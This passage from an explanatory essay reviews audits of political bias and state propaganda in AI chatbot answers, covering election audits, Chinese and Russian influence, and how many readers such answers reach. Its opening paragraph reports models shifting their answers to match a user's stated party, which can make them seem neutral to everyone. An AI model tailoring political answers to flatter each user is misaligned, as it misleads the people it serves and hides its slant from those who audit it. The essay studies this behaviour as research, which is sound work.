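The answers also depend on who is asking. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a project in which researchers questioned a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. To varying degrees, the models changed their answers when a user wrote something like "I am a Democrat". An audit misses this effect if its questions don't identify the user's politics. An assistant that agrees with each user's politics could seem neutral to all of them.

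Some audits count bias together with other faults. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, and 90 per cent of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error. An answer could fail for citing a poor source without favouring anyone, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't measure partisan slant.

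The evidence about parties therefore supports the laundering argument less well than the evidence about states. Waight and colleagues could match web pages with scripts from the Chinese government, but the Danish researchers had no comparable text from the Red–Green Alliance. An assistant can lean towards a party's positions because journalists, academics or the developer's staff share them. In that case, users may still be persuaded of those positions, but no party has avoided being discounted as a source by hiding its authorship.

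### How much of this reaches readers

Most audits use questions that researchers wrote, so Waight and colleagues also collected political questions that people had asked ChatGPT in Chinese. Half the requests were for text such as school essays and work documents, while 30 per cent were for information or opinions. The models were again more favourable to Xi and the Communist Party when they answered these questions in Chinese. But someone who needs an essay for a Chinese school may want the official line and may copy it without believing it.

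The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month, or roughly one for every 900 residents. The researchers had no records of conversations, so they combined survey data on chatbot use with the popularity of Ukraine in Google searches and other estimates. An error at any step would affect the total.

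None of these audits measured whether readers believed the answers. Some users might recognise a state's language without being told where it came from. Messing found that DeepSeek V4 Pro used the phrase "whole-process people's democracy" even in English. Many Chinese readers would know that phrase as the Party's and could discount it as they would a newspaper editorial, but most foreign readers would not recognise it.
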